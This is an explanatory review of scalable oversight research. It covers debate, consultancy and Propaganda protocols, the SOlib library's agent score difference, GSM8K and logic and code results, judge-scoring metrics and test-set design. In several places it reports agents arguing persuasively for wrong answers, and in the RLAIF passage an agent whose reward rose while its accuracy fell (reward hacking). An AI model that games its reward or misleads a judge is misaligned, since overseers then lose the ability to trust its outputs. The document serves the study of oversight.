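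It is unclear what `run` should return if an agent has abandoned its assigned answer. If it still returns the judge's probability for the original answer, a cooperative agent that drops every false answer as soon as it sees the true one would push that probability close to zero in the false run. ASD would then be nearly perfect even if the judge simply accepted whatever the two agents agreed on. ASD is supposed to measure what happens when an agent tries to win with either answer, but a high score here would mostly reflect Jiang and colleagues' assumption that their agents generally follow instructions and reason reliably.

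Task decomposition, as in iterated amplification, has a different problem. A user can put the whole tree of calls inside `run`, but the dataset assigns an answer only to the top-level question. Suppose one agent has to defend 11 in the rolls problem, and a fresh copy of it has to say how many rolls the baker sold in the afternoon. If the copy honestly answers 13, the argument for 11 fails, but only because the copy wasn't trying to deceive anyone. If the copy is supposed to lie as well, someone has to choose the lie. The obvious choice here is 4, but a long proof could go wrong in hundreds of places, and the protocol's score would depend on which one the experimenter chose.

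Open-ended answers don't fit the current library either, because they don't come in true and false pairs. Using graded values instead would require a small code change so that the experiment method loops over several rated answers.

### The 2025 run

The first test of the library used 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The problems require arithmetic, so they suited the calculator that the researchers gave to some of the agents.

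GSM8K comes with correct solutions but no wrong ones, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a wrong solution for each problem. It had to brainstorm possible mistakes, draft at least three wrong solutions, assess how plausible each one was and submit the best. The instructions called for conceptual mistakes, such as confusing "more" with "less" or subtracting two numbers in the wrong order, because an agent with a calculator would hardly ever add two numbers wrongly. Each wrong solution was also supposed to match the format of the correct one, avoid absurd results such as a negative height, and write out its faulty step, because a missing step might give it away.

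The instructions also warned against stylistic differences that would let a weak model spot the wrong solution without understanding the mathematics. Any that remained would have helped the naive judge as well as the others, making it harder for a protocol to show an advantage.

GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3, only without one because its tool calls were unreliable. All four models date from 2024.

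The run covered ten protocol settings. Debaters spoke either at the same time or one after the other, and consultancies began with either the consultant or the questioner. The table gives the ASD and the expected judge score, both calculated with Brier scoring. The last column shows the average probability that the judge put on the truth, calculated from ASD as 0.5 + ASD/4.

| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score | Mean probability on the truth |
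|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.423 | −0.142 | 0.86 |
| Debate, sequential, 2 turns | 1.387 | −0.151 | 0.85 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 2 turns | 1.383 | −0.158 | 0.85 |
| Debate, sequential, 4 turns | 1.366 | −0.156 | 0.84 |
| Naive judge | 1.235 | −0.238 | 0.81 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 | 0.81 |
| Consultancy, questioner starts, 2 turns | 0.367 | −0.545 | 0.59 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts, 2 turns | 0.348 | −0.562 | 0.59 |
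| Consultancy, consultant starts, 4 turns | 0.327 | −0.629 | 0.58 |
| Consultancy, questioner starts, 4 turns | 0.283 | −0.626 | 0.57 |

The conversion is reliable for the naive judge and approximately correct for debate. For Propaganda and consultancy, it assumes the simpler of the two Brier formulas.

Debate therefore did best, but it had limited room to improve on the naive judge. GPT-4o mini already gave the right answer a probability of 81% without help, and the best debate setting added about five percentage points. The difference in incentives is even smaller. If the average scores are put into the softmax rule with β = 1, an agent would argue for the truth 81% of the time under the best debate setting and 77% of the time if rewarded according to the naive judge's belief.

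Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat Propaganda as a stand-in for training on human feedback, since a human rater also reads one answer from one model and rates it. The naive judge stands in for supervised learning, where people supply the labels. On this reading, human-feedback training gives an agent no more reason to be honest than supervised learning does. The judge's beliefs were also worse under Propaganda, with an expected score of −0.341 compared with −0.238. Hearing one side seems to have made the judge more confident but not more accurate.

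In all four consultancy settings, the judge did worse than it would have by guessing 50% every time. Its scores ranged from −0.545 to −0.629, while always guessing 50% scores −0.5 and a perfect judge scores 0.

The set-up may have inflated debate's lead. The judge had to reply with only the symbol of the answer it chose, so it could not work through the problem in writing. A debate transcript supplies worked steps from both sides, so some of debate's lead could come from the judge reading calculations that it might have done itself if the prompt had allowed it. A naive judge that could reason before answering would be a stricter baseline and easy to add.

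### How much 100 questions can resolve

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The naive judge put an average probability of 0.19 on the wrong answer. Squaring a probability cannot increase it, so the mean squared error on one answer is at most 0.19. The judge's expected score of −0.238 must therefore count the squared error on both answers, and halving 0.238 gives a mean squared error of 0.119 per answer. Together with the average error of 0.19, this implies that the judge's probability for the correct answer had a standard deviation of about 0.29 across questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average is about 0.029.

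The same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.022 for the best debate setting. Debate leads by 0.047 in mean probability. If the two averages came from unrelated sets of questions, that lead would be only 1.3 standard errors of the difference, which chance could easily produce.

Both averages came from the same questions. Questions that are hard for the naive judge are probably hard after a debate too, so comparing the protocols question by question removes some of the variation caused by that shared difficulty. The lead is about 1.8 standard errors if the correlation between the two sets of beliefs is 0.5, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, or about 2.3 if the correlation is 0.7. The correlation can't be calculated from the averages, but it is easy to compute from the judge's probabilities for each question.

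This estimate is crude. Each debate figure combines several agents, so it probably varies somewhat less than the calculation assumes. But picking the best of four debate settings exaggerates the lead. Using the average of all four, 1.39, reduces the lead to 0.039. All four settings beat the naive judge, but they shared the same questions and judge, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

With a correlation of 0.5, a test would need about 240 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.047, and about 360 to detect one of 0.039. GSM8K has thousands of problems, more than enough for either test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiments as small and demonstrative, and say they made many of their choices because of cost and the research credits they could get.

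The differences among the debate settings are too small to interpret. Going from two turns to four lowered ASD slightly in sequential debate and raised it slightly in simultaneous debate. Pallavi Sudhir's group reports that the number of turns had no effect but wants to test this finding on harder questions. The group suggests FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which debaters might use formal proof as a tool. Harder questions seem like the right test, because debaters may have nothing left to settle about a school arithmetic problem after two turns.

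### Does debate get better with more persuasive agents?

For debate, all four slopes of ASD against expected agent score were positive, ranging from 0.67 to 1.96. The researchers took this as a sign that honesty becomes more attractive as agents become more capable. The four consultancy slopes ranged from −7.16 to 6.82, and Propaganda had the steepest slope of all, at 12.06.

Each slope is fitted to only five points, one per agent, so it can be unstable. The consultancy slopes, for example, changed sign when the researchers changed who spoke first.

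For debate there is also a mathematical reason to expect an upward slope. Suppose each model debates a copy of itself, so that the judge's two probabilities add up to 1, and let $q$ be the judge's belief in the truth. Under the simpler Brier formula, the agent earns $2q-1$ when it defends the truth and $-(2q-1)$ when it defends the falsehood. If it defends the truth with propensity $\pi$, its expected score is

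$$(2\pi - 1)(2q - 1)$$

while its ASD is $2(2q-1)$. When $q$ is above one half, raising it raises $\pi$ too, so the expected score and ASD go up together. The two would rise together even if the agents differed only in how clearly they explained the problem, with no difference at all in their ability to mislead. (If the roles had equal weight instead, every agent would have an expected score of exactly zero and there would be no slope to plot.) The debate slopes are therefore weak evidence about what more persuasive agents would do. A measure of persuasiveness taken from separate debates, such as an Elo rating against a fixed set of opponents, would avoid most of the problem.

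### The consultancy result

By far the largest difference in the table is between Propaganda, with an ASD of 1.23, and consultancy, with at most 0.37. The gap is this large even though the judge hears from a single agent with an assigned answer in both, and the only planned difference is that consultancy includes questions. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 100 questions.

Consultants had consistently high average scores, meaning that the judge tended to believe them whichever answer they defended. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that interaction made the judge easier to manipulate, at least when the judge was GPT-4o mini. This is plausible, since a question gives the consultant a chance to explain away a problem the judge raised.

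However, the agents' instructions also differed. Consultants were told that their only goal was to convince, and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Agents in Propaganda were given the same instructions as debaters. They were also told to argue for the assigned answer whatever they believed, but were advised to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make it right. In addition, they were told that an opponent would argue for the other answer, which was untrue in Propaganda. An agent that expects a rebuttal may well be more careful about what it says.

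The judge's instructions may also have affected the results. The prompt for the final verdict did not repeat the questioner's warning about dishonest consultants and was simply a request for the most informed judgment based on the information provided.

Three other explanations for the weakness of one-sided argument don't account for the gap, because they apply equally to Propaganda. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* traces consultancy's poor results to these causes: the judge doesn't know how strong the case for the other answer is, cannot compare arguments side by side, and is easier to exploit when there is no adversary.

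Running Propaganda with the consultants' instructions would separate the effect of the judge's questions from the effect of the wording. This would take 1,000 short runs, two for each combination of 100 questions and five agents. Until someone does this, the consultancy figures are weak evidence that a judge should not ask questions.

### The August 2024 experiment

The same three researchers had already tested debate on GSM8K in *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, posted on 6 August 2024. They generated 100 wrong answers, with proofs, and measured how accurate four judges were with no help, with a consultant and with a one-turn debate. The judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than with no help, and were only slightly more accurate with debate than with a consultant.

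| | August 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Agents | Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Calculator | None reported | In two of five agent configurations |
| Debate length | One turn | Two or four turns |
| One-sided protocols | Consultancy | Propaganda, and consultancy with questions |
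| Main scores | Judge accuracy and Elo ratings | ASD and expected judge score |
| Debate compared with naive judge | No consistent gain | Ahead in all four settings, by 0.03 to 0.05 in mean probability |

The two results may be compatible, despite appearing contradictory. Debate could help some judges and not others, and the 2025 run could have found a small gain because it used a judge that debate helps. Kenton's group had found much the same on questions without hidden text, where debate beat the naive judge for only one of four judges.

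The two experiments' consultancy results agree fairly well if the August version of consultancy is compared with what SOlib calls Propaganda. In the August description, the judge hears arguments from one consultant, with no mention of questions, which is much closer to Propaganda than to SOlib's interactive consultancy. Debate was slightly ahead of consultancy in August, and in 2025 it was slightly ahead of Propaganda, by about 0.03 to 0.05 in mean probability. Debate was far ahead of interactive consultancy in 2025, but only that experiment appears to have tested the interactive form.

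The choice of agents also made the earlier test harder for debate. In that August test, GPT-4o judged much weaker debaters, such as Llama 2 7B, which could give it little help with school mathematics. In 2025, the researchers deliberately chose agents stronger than the judge.

The August experiment also ran a round-robin tournament among the seven debaters to estimate their persuasiveness, and the rankings were odd. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked it second to last. GPT-4o ranked itself fifth and GPT-3.5 Turbo first. The researchers saw some evidence that judges favor debaters similar to themselves, since GPT-3.5 Turbo chose its own arguments most often and Llama 2 7B most often chose those of the larger Llama 2. But GPT-4o's ranking of itself doesn't fit that pattern very well.

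These rankings affect how to interpret the finding that more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. If GPT-4o loses to Llama 2 13B in front of three of four judges, winning a one-turn debate probably has little to do with understanding the problem. The experiment may have shown that these judges rewarded the wrong qualities, which is a problem for debate. But it included no group of debaters who were persuasive because they reasoned well.

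ASD could have made the comparison more direct. If anyone kept the August judges' probabilities, ASD could be calculated for each judge without running new debates. Someone could also rerun the four August judges in SOlib with the 2025 agents and questions. If debate beat the naive judge for only some of them, the choice of judge would be the most likely explanation for the difference between the two experiments.

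### Who has reused the code

No known study from outside the original team has used SOlib, more than a year and a half after its presentation at ICLR 2025. Other groups may have used it without publishing, but the library is meant to let different groups compare protocols, which requires published results.

Later projects have released their own code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has a separate public repository. The project *synthetic scalable oversight*, which trains tiny models in simplified environments as a substitute for experiments with large ones, released a library called AgoraForge. This may be partly because SOlib is poorly suited to the kinds of protocol that researchers have lately wanted to test. A group whose agents choose their own answers would have to rewrite SOlib's central loop before it could use the rest of the library.

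Two older debate projects also made their code public. Samuel Arnesen maintains a repository from the New York University project that produced *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. It covers training models to debate, which SOlib's first run did not attempt. In an early account of the project, the researchers said they hoped that open models and open code would support research outside the major AI companies.

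Khan and colleagues released the code for their QuALITY debates, including a script for a small-scale reproduction. At least one outsider has run the code, with GPT-4 Turbo and six protocols. That person had planned to use a Llama base model, which lacks the later training that tends to make models more truthful, but technical difficulties and lack of time prevented this. A shared library should make it easy to change the model in this way.

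Both repositories were built for questions about a story that the judge can't see. SOlib's protocols start from a context that the agent and judge share, but users could easily adapt the library to hide the story from the judge. An agent is a function that returns text, so a user could write one that looks up the story for each question and uses it privately to produce that text. The `run` method would also need to check that quotations are genuine. Users could then compare Khan's version of debate with SOlib's own protocols on the same QuALITY questions, using the same judge and calculating an ASD for each protocol.

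## Other single scores and what each rewards

The groups that wrote their own code instead of using SOlib also chose their own scores. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a correlation coefficient. Both scores suit a yes-or-no task in which an agent called the proposer gives its own answer and the judge accepts or rejects it.

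### Four scores for the same judge

The judge can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Four common scores combine these two mistakes differently.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.
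- Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In other words, it is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge who guesses scores 0.
- Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for acceptances and one for rejections.

If $TP$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $TN$ the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, and $E$ the number of mistakes of both kinds, then

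$$\text{Macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+E} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+E}\right)$$

A judge who always agrees with a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 0.608. The judge accepts every right answer and rejects no wrong ones, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and J is 1 − 1 = 0. F1 is 1.216/(1.216 + 0.392) = 0.756 for acceptances and 0 for rejections, so macro-F1 is 0.378.

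As with OpenTrust, accuracy gives this judge credit for what the proposer knows. The same thing happens less obviously with judges who do some checking. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, whatever the task:

| Proposer is right | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| 75% of the time | 0.813 | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
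| 90% of the time | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.35 |

Accuracy rises by 22 points even though the judge has not improved. Macro-F1 also changes, but much less. This matters for a shared benchmark because proposers are right more often on some tasks than on others.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing AI judges, for a reason that is easiest to see with J. If a model is right a share $x$ of the time, the judge accepts a share $TPR \cdot x + FPR \cdot (1-x)$ of its answers, where $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When $x$ rises by $\Delta x$, the share of acceptances rises by

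$$(TPR - FPR)\,\Delta x = J\,\Delta x$$

With the judge in the table, a model whose answers are correct 10 percentage points more often has them accepted only 3.5 points more often. If acceptance is the training reward, J is therefore the fraction of a real improvement in accuracy that shows up in the reward. This assumes that the judge's two rates stay the same, which stops being true if the model learns to write more convincing wrong answers.

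The choice of score can change which judge looks better. In one case from Collot and colleagues, two judges checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations. The first judge found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second found 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. Someone who has to investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably prefer the second.

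They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, defining the best judge as the one that ranked five models most accurately. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The advantage is modest, even though the task closely matches the argument for J.

Balanced accuracy also becomes noisy when one kind of answer is rare. If a proposer is right on 95 of 100 questions, changing the verdict on one wrong answer moves balanced accuracy by 10 points and accuracy by 1 point.

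### The exchange over macro-F1

In June 2026, Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 QuALITY debate study, questioned the use of macro-F1 in a comment under *When does debate help a weak judge*. Earlier experiments gave agents right and wrong answers equally often, so accuracy measured both debate and consultancy fairly. Michael worried that macro-F1 would favour debate merely because judges accept answers more often in consultancy. Michael's example was a judge who guesses at random, accepting 50% of answers in debate and 90% in consultancy. Michael gave the scores as 0.5 for debate and 0.18 for consultancy.

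The second figure, 0.18, matches the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1, the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, but it is not macro-F1. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 90% of them at random has an F1 score of 0.643 for acceptances and 0.167 for rejections, so macro-F1 is their average, 0.405. This correction shrinks debate's lead when both judges are guessing, but the lead is still 9.5 points, more than the 7.3 points by which debate led in one of the real comparisons on code.

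*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives the general rule that, with two classes, a guesser's macro-F1 reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when the share of answers accepted matches the share that are right. Accepting half the answers therefore maximises a guesser's macro-F1 only when half of them are right.

Ethan Elasky, who co-wrote the post, replied that the proposers in this study were right more than half the time, so accuracy would make consultancy look better than it is. Elasky's example was the judge with the four scores above, which always agrees and has an accuracy of 0.608. Elasky said this happened when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 under consultancy, but the error rates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* imply that Opus 4.5 rejected 14 of 47 wrong answers. Opus 4.5's macro-F1 was 0.615.

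Elasky acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge says yes, and estimated how much this mattered for the stronger Qwen pair on programming problems. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy, although only 73.7% were correct. Judges who guessed at those acceptance rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about 1 point, while the actual gap was 14. For the Opus pair, the same calculation gives a gap of about 2 points, while the actual gap was 16.

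Elasky also recomputed the results with other scores. The table shows the score under debate minus the score under consultancy, in percentage points.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.8 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.1 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
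| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +6.4 | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The main conclusion is the same with accuracy and balanced accuracy. Debate's lead in the first five rows is statistically significant with both, and none of the last three differences is significant with either. Youden's J must give the same significance results as balanced accuracy, because a difference in J is always twice the difference in balanced accuracy.

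Any of these scores can show whether debate helped, but where it helped most depends on the score. On math, the stronger Qwen pair has the second-largest gain of all by macro-F1 but the smallest of the five significant gains by accuracy.

### How Youden's J relates to the agent score difference

A yes-or-no verdict amounts to a probability of 1 for an answer the judge accepts and 0 for one the judge rejects. If an experimenter runs both roles on every question, the average of $p_{\text{true}}$ is then the true-positive rate and the average of $p_{\text{false}}$ is the false-positive rate. The Brier version of ASD that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give in their footnote becomes

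$$\mathrm{ASD}_{\text{Brier}} = 2\,(TPR - FPR) = 2J$$

The Brier version that scores each run separately gives the same result, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the choice of formula matters only when the judge reports probabilities in between. Log ASD cannot be used with 0 and 1, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

Some older results are easier to convert to J. When half the assigned answers are right, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Khan's human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy, which gives J values of 0.76 and 0.56.

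Researchers usually measure ASD and J on different sets of answers. Elasky's team calculated J from the answers the proposer chose, not from both answers to each question, so the right answers came mostly from questions that were easy for the proposer and the wrong ones from questions that were hard for it.

The two measures can then differ completely. A judge might go only by how hard a question looks, accepting any answer to an easy-looking question and rejecting any answer to a hard-looking one. If the proposer is right on all the easy-looking questions and wrong on all the hard-looking ones, J is 1. But if an agent defends both answers to every question, the judge cannot tell true answers from false ones and accepts both equally often, so ASD is 0.

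The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose the judge always accepts the true answer and never the false one on the easy half of the questions, but accepts 80% of answers, true or false, on the hard half. With both roles on every question, the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.4, a difference of 0.5. With the same proposer as before, the rates are 1 and 0.8, so J is only 0.2, which better reflects the mistakes this proposer actually makes.

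### Whether the judge found the actual error

All the scores so far count a rejection as correct if the answer is wrong, even if the judge's objection is nonsense. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scored the verdict and the reason separately, using solutions in which experts had marked the errors. A model had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, identify the marked error. The models worked alone, but researchers could score a judge's explanation after a debate in the same way.

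Models that gave correct verdicts did not always identify the errors. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o gave about as many correct verdicts as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at identifying the errors. In the hardest set, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and the best model found the fault in only 40% of them.

However, human experts found 26%, so some of the difficulty probably comes from disagreement about what the error is. The scoring adds uncertainty too, because a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. On some of the sets, only the first error in a solution counted, so a judge who reported a real but later error would get no credit. A judge who listed ten suspicions might include the right one by luck, so a score of this kind should also count invented errors, as the OpenAI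 study of bug-finding critics did.

With the gpt-oss models on code, debate barely changed macro-F1, but it changed how the judge worked. For *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky's team had Claude Opus review a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. It found that the judge had checked the answer for itself in 82% of them under consultancy and only 31% under debate. No human checked these labels, but the difference is too large to dismiss. In one debate about a short program, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

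### Whether the protocol beats deference

Another approach compares people's accuracy with what they would have scored by accepting everything the model told them. Recchia and colleagues did this in *Confirmation bias*, using a model that was right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, people who discussed the questions with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. People who also read a short argument for each answer reached 73%. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online. They scored 74%, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up.

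These freelancers had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since Recchia's difference score, which resembles ASD, was positive for them. They still failed to beat deference, because that requires more than some ability to tell the two apart.

On a question with two options, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. A judge gains by rejecting wrong answers and loses by rejecting right ones. If the model is right with probability $\pi$, the judge beats deference only when

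$$(1-\pi) \times TNR > \pi \times FNR$$

where $TNR$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $FNR$ is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge in the table near the start of this section rejects 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 8 to 1. That beats deference until the model is right eight times as often as it is wrong, or about 89% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy of 89.5% is half a point worse than deference, although J is still 0.35.

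If a protocol fails to beat deference, the judge's verdicts could still be useful as a training reward or for deciding which answers an expert should check. A protocol can also beat deference without the judge evaluating the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest, where the model is right 75% of the time. The person scores 85% without checking anything, compared with 70% if they had guessed on the questions they didn't know. Recchia and colleagues suspected that people used this strategy in the MMLU trial. Future experiments could test for it by recording which answers people are sure of before they see the model's.

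Recchia's team knew of no public test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. Protocols with model judges have at least beaten deference, which means accepting every answer. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, deference would be right 73.7% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports error rates that imply a judge accuracy of 80.5% under consultancy and 87.9% under debate.

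### What a single number hides

The Opus results on logic puzzles show how different two judges with the same score can be. The proposer gave 72 right answers and 47 wrong ones. The counts and scores below follow from the published error rates, and the macro-F1 figures match the published ones.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
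|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and debate | 22 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.518 |
| Answer and consultancy | 33 | 3 | 0.697 | 0.628 | 0.615 | 0.256 |
| Answer only | 19 | 25 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.249 |

The last two rows are within a point of each other on three of the four scores, even though the consultant's defence made the judge accept 14 more wrong answers and reject 22 fewer right ones. Accuracy differs more between the two rows, but only because it counts every mistake equally and there were more right answers than wrong ones.

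Whether consultancy was an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats accepting a wrong answer as the more serious error in training, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. On that view, the judge who saw only the answer may be preferable to the one who heard a consultant, even though the answer-only judge had the lowest accuracy. Publishing all four counts would let readers weight the errors as they choose and calculate any of these scores.

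A score measured only once can also miss changes over time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracks the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which falls if the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. When the researchers trained an agent without a critic, its reward kept rising while this correlation and the agent's own accuracy fell. A measurement taken before training would have missed this decline, and the agent would have seemed to be improving if the researchers had tracked only its reward.

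## Which tasks a common test set needs

All of these scores compare the judge's verdict with an answer key, so their reliability depends on the quality of the questions and the key. A common test set needs correct labels, an agent that is better at the task than the judge, wrong answers that a judge might believe, questions that models have not mastered, and a record of the location of the error in each wrong solution. Most well-known datasets lack at least one of these.

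### What each requirement rules out

BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 Python tasks, lacks reliable labels. A program counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the task, and some of those tests are wrong. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten dates, but a program must return nine to pass. A judge who accepts a correct program for this task is therefore marked wrong.

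Random labelling errors do limited harm. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1)$$

so the measured difference between two protocols is the true difference times $1-2e$. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 90% and a five-point lead shrinks to four. Errors that interact with the arguments are worse, because they can reverse a ranking. If a debate helps the judge see that a program meets its specification, and a faulty test then fails the program, debate looks worse for having worked.

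BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, often fails to provide an information gap between agent and judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that even when the article is hidden from the judge, language models probably know many of the facts already. QuALITY has this gap, but they point out that in experiments by Khan and colleagues, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments.

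An obvious way to check for a capability gap is to measure how often each model solves the task alone. On the logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge solved 12.5%. The gaps on contest programming were much smaller, at 8.5 points for the stronger Qwen pair and 8.7 for the gpt-oss pair. Despite these similar gaps, debate helped the Qwen judge but not the gpt-oss judge, so a test set should also record how well each model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

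PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic logic problems, lacks plausible wrong answers, at least in the version Kenton's group used. The group made each wrong answer by swapping "is" with "is not" in a correct chain of reasoning, and a skilled liar would probably choose a subtler error.

Converting a multiple-choice dataset to two options can remove plausible wrong answers. Most debate experiments need exactly two answers, so Kenton's group generally kept the correct one and picked a wrong one at random. Suppose a judge can rule out two of the three wrong answers but can't distinguish the third from the correct one. The judge is right 50% of the time with all four options, and also when choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. If the wrong answer is picked at random, the judge is always right in two cases out of three and guesses in the other, which gives 83%. A protocol can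 then improve accuracy by at most 17 points instead of 50.

HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, is unsuitable for a common test set because models have saturated it, scoring about as high as the labels allow. A judge who has mastered a task has little to gain from any protocol. If only the agent has mastered it, experimenters can still assign the agent wrong answers to defend, but in protocols where the agent chooses its own answer, it will make hardly any mistakes for the judge to catch.

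Elasky and Nakasako encountered this problem in February 2026. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, both proposed solutions were correct in 82% of rounds on a repaired version of BigCodeBench, but in only 44% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. They then let the agent write four speeches and use the best. In the format with one proposed solution, this improved debate relative to consultancy by 10.5 points on the puzzles but worsened it by 1.9 points on the code. The difference in difficulty is a likely reason, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

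Marking competition mathematics only on the final answer doesn't show where the errors are. In one trial debate from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the proposer wrongly answered 300 to a problem about 25 students and some candy, and the critic called the derivation sound. In another, the critic accepted the main step without checking it, but an answer key would count the debate as a success because the final number was right. Elasky's team left such problems out of its main experiments for this reason, although it added three sets of them in June 2026.

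### Nine datasets and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the widest common test of its time at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and turned every question into a choice between two answers.

| Dataset | Contents | Wrong answer | What the agent has that the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | Tempting wrong option | The story |
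| BoolQ | Wikipedia articles | The opposite of the correct yes or no | The article |
| GPQA, extractive version | Graduate-level science | Random wrong option, sometimes an easy one | An expert's explanation |
| GPQA | The same science questions | Random wrong option | Ability only |
| MMLU | School and college exams | Random wrong option | Ability only |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | A model-written program with the wrong result | Ability only |
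| PrOntoQA | Synthetic logic | Correct reasoning with statements negated | Ability only |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs | Random wrong option | Ability only |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Random wrong option | Ability only |

GPQA appears twice, which allows a direct comparison of an information gap with a capability gap on the same material. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the hidden text explains why the correct answer is correct, so a debater defending the wrong answer has to quote from a document that refutes that answer.

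The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the agent in the main experiments, and it was the only judge that could handle questions with images. The study used about five million model calls, or roughly 4,300 per question. Each three-round debate took 24 calls to generate candidate speeches and six to choose among them, and the researchers repeated the debates with many variations.

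The six protocols were the naive judge, a judge who could read the hidden article, assigned consultancy, debate, open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater defended its preferred answer and the other had to oppose it.

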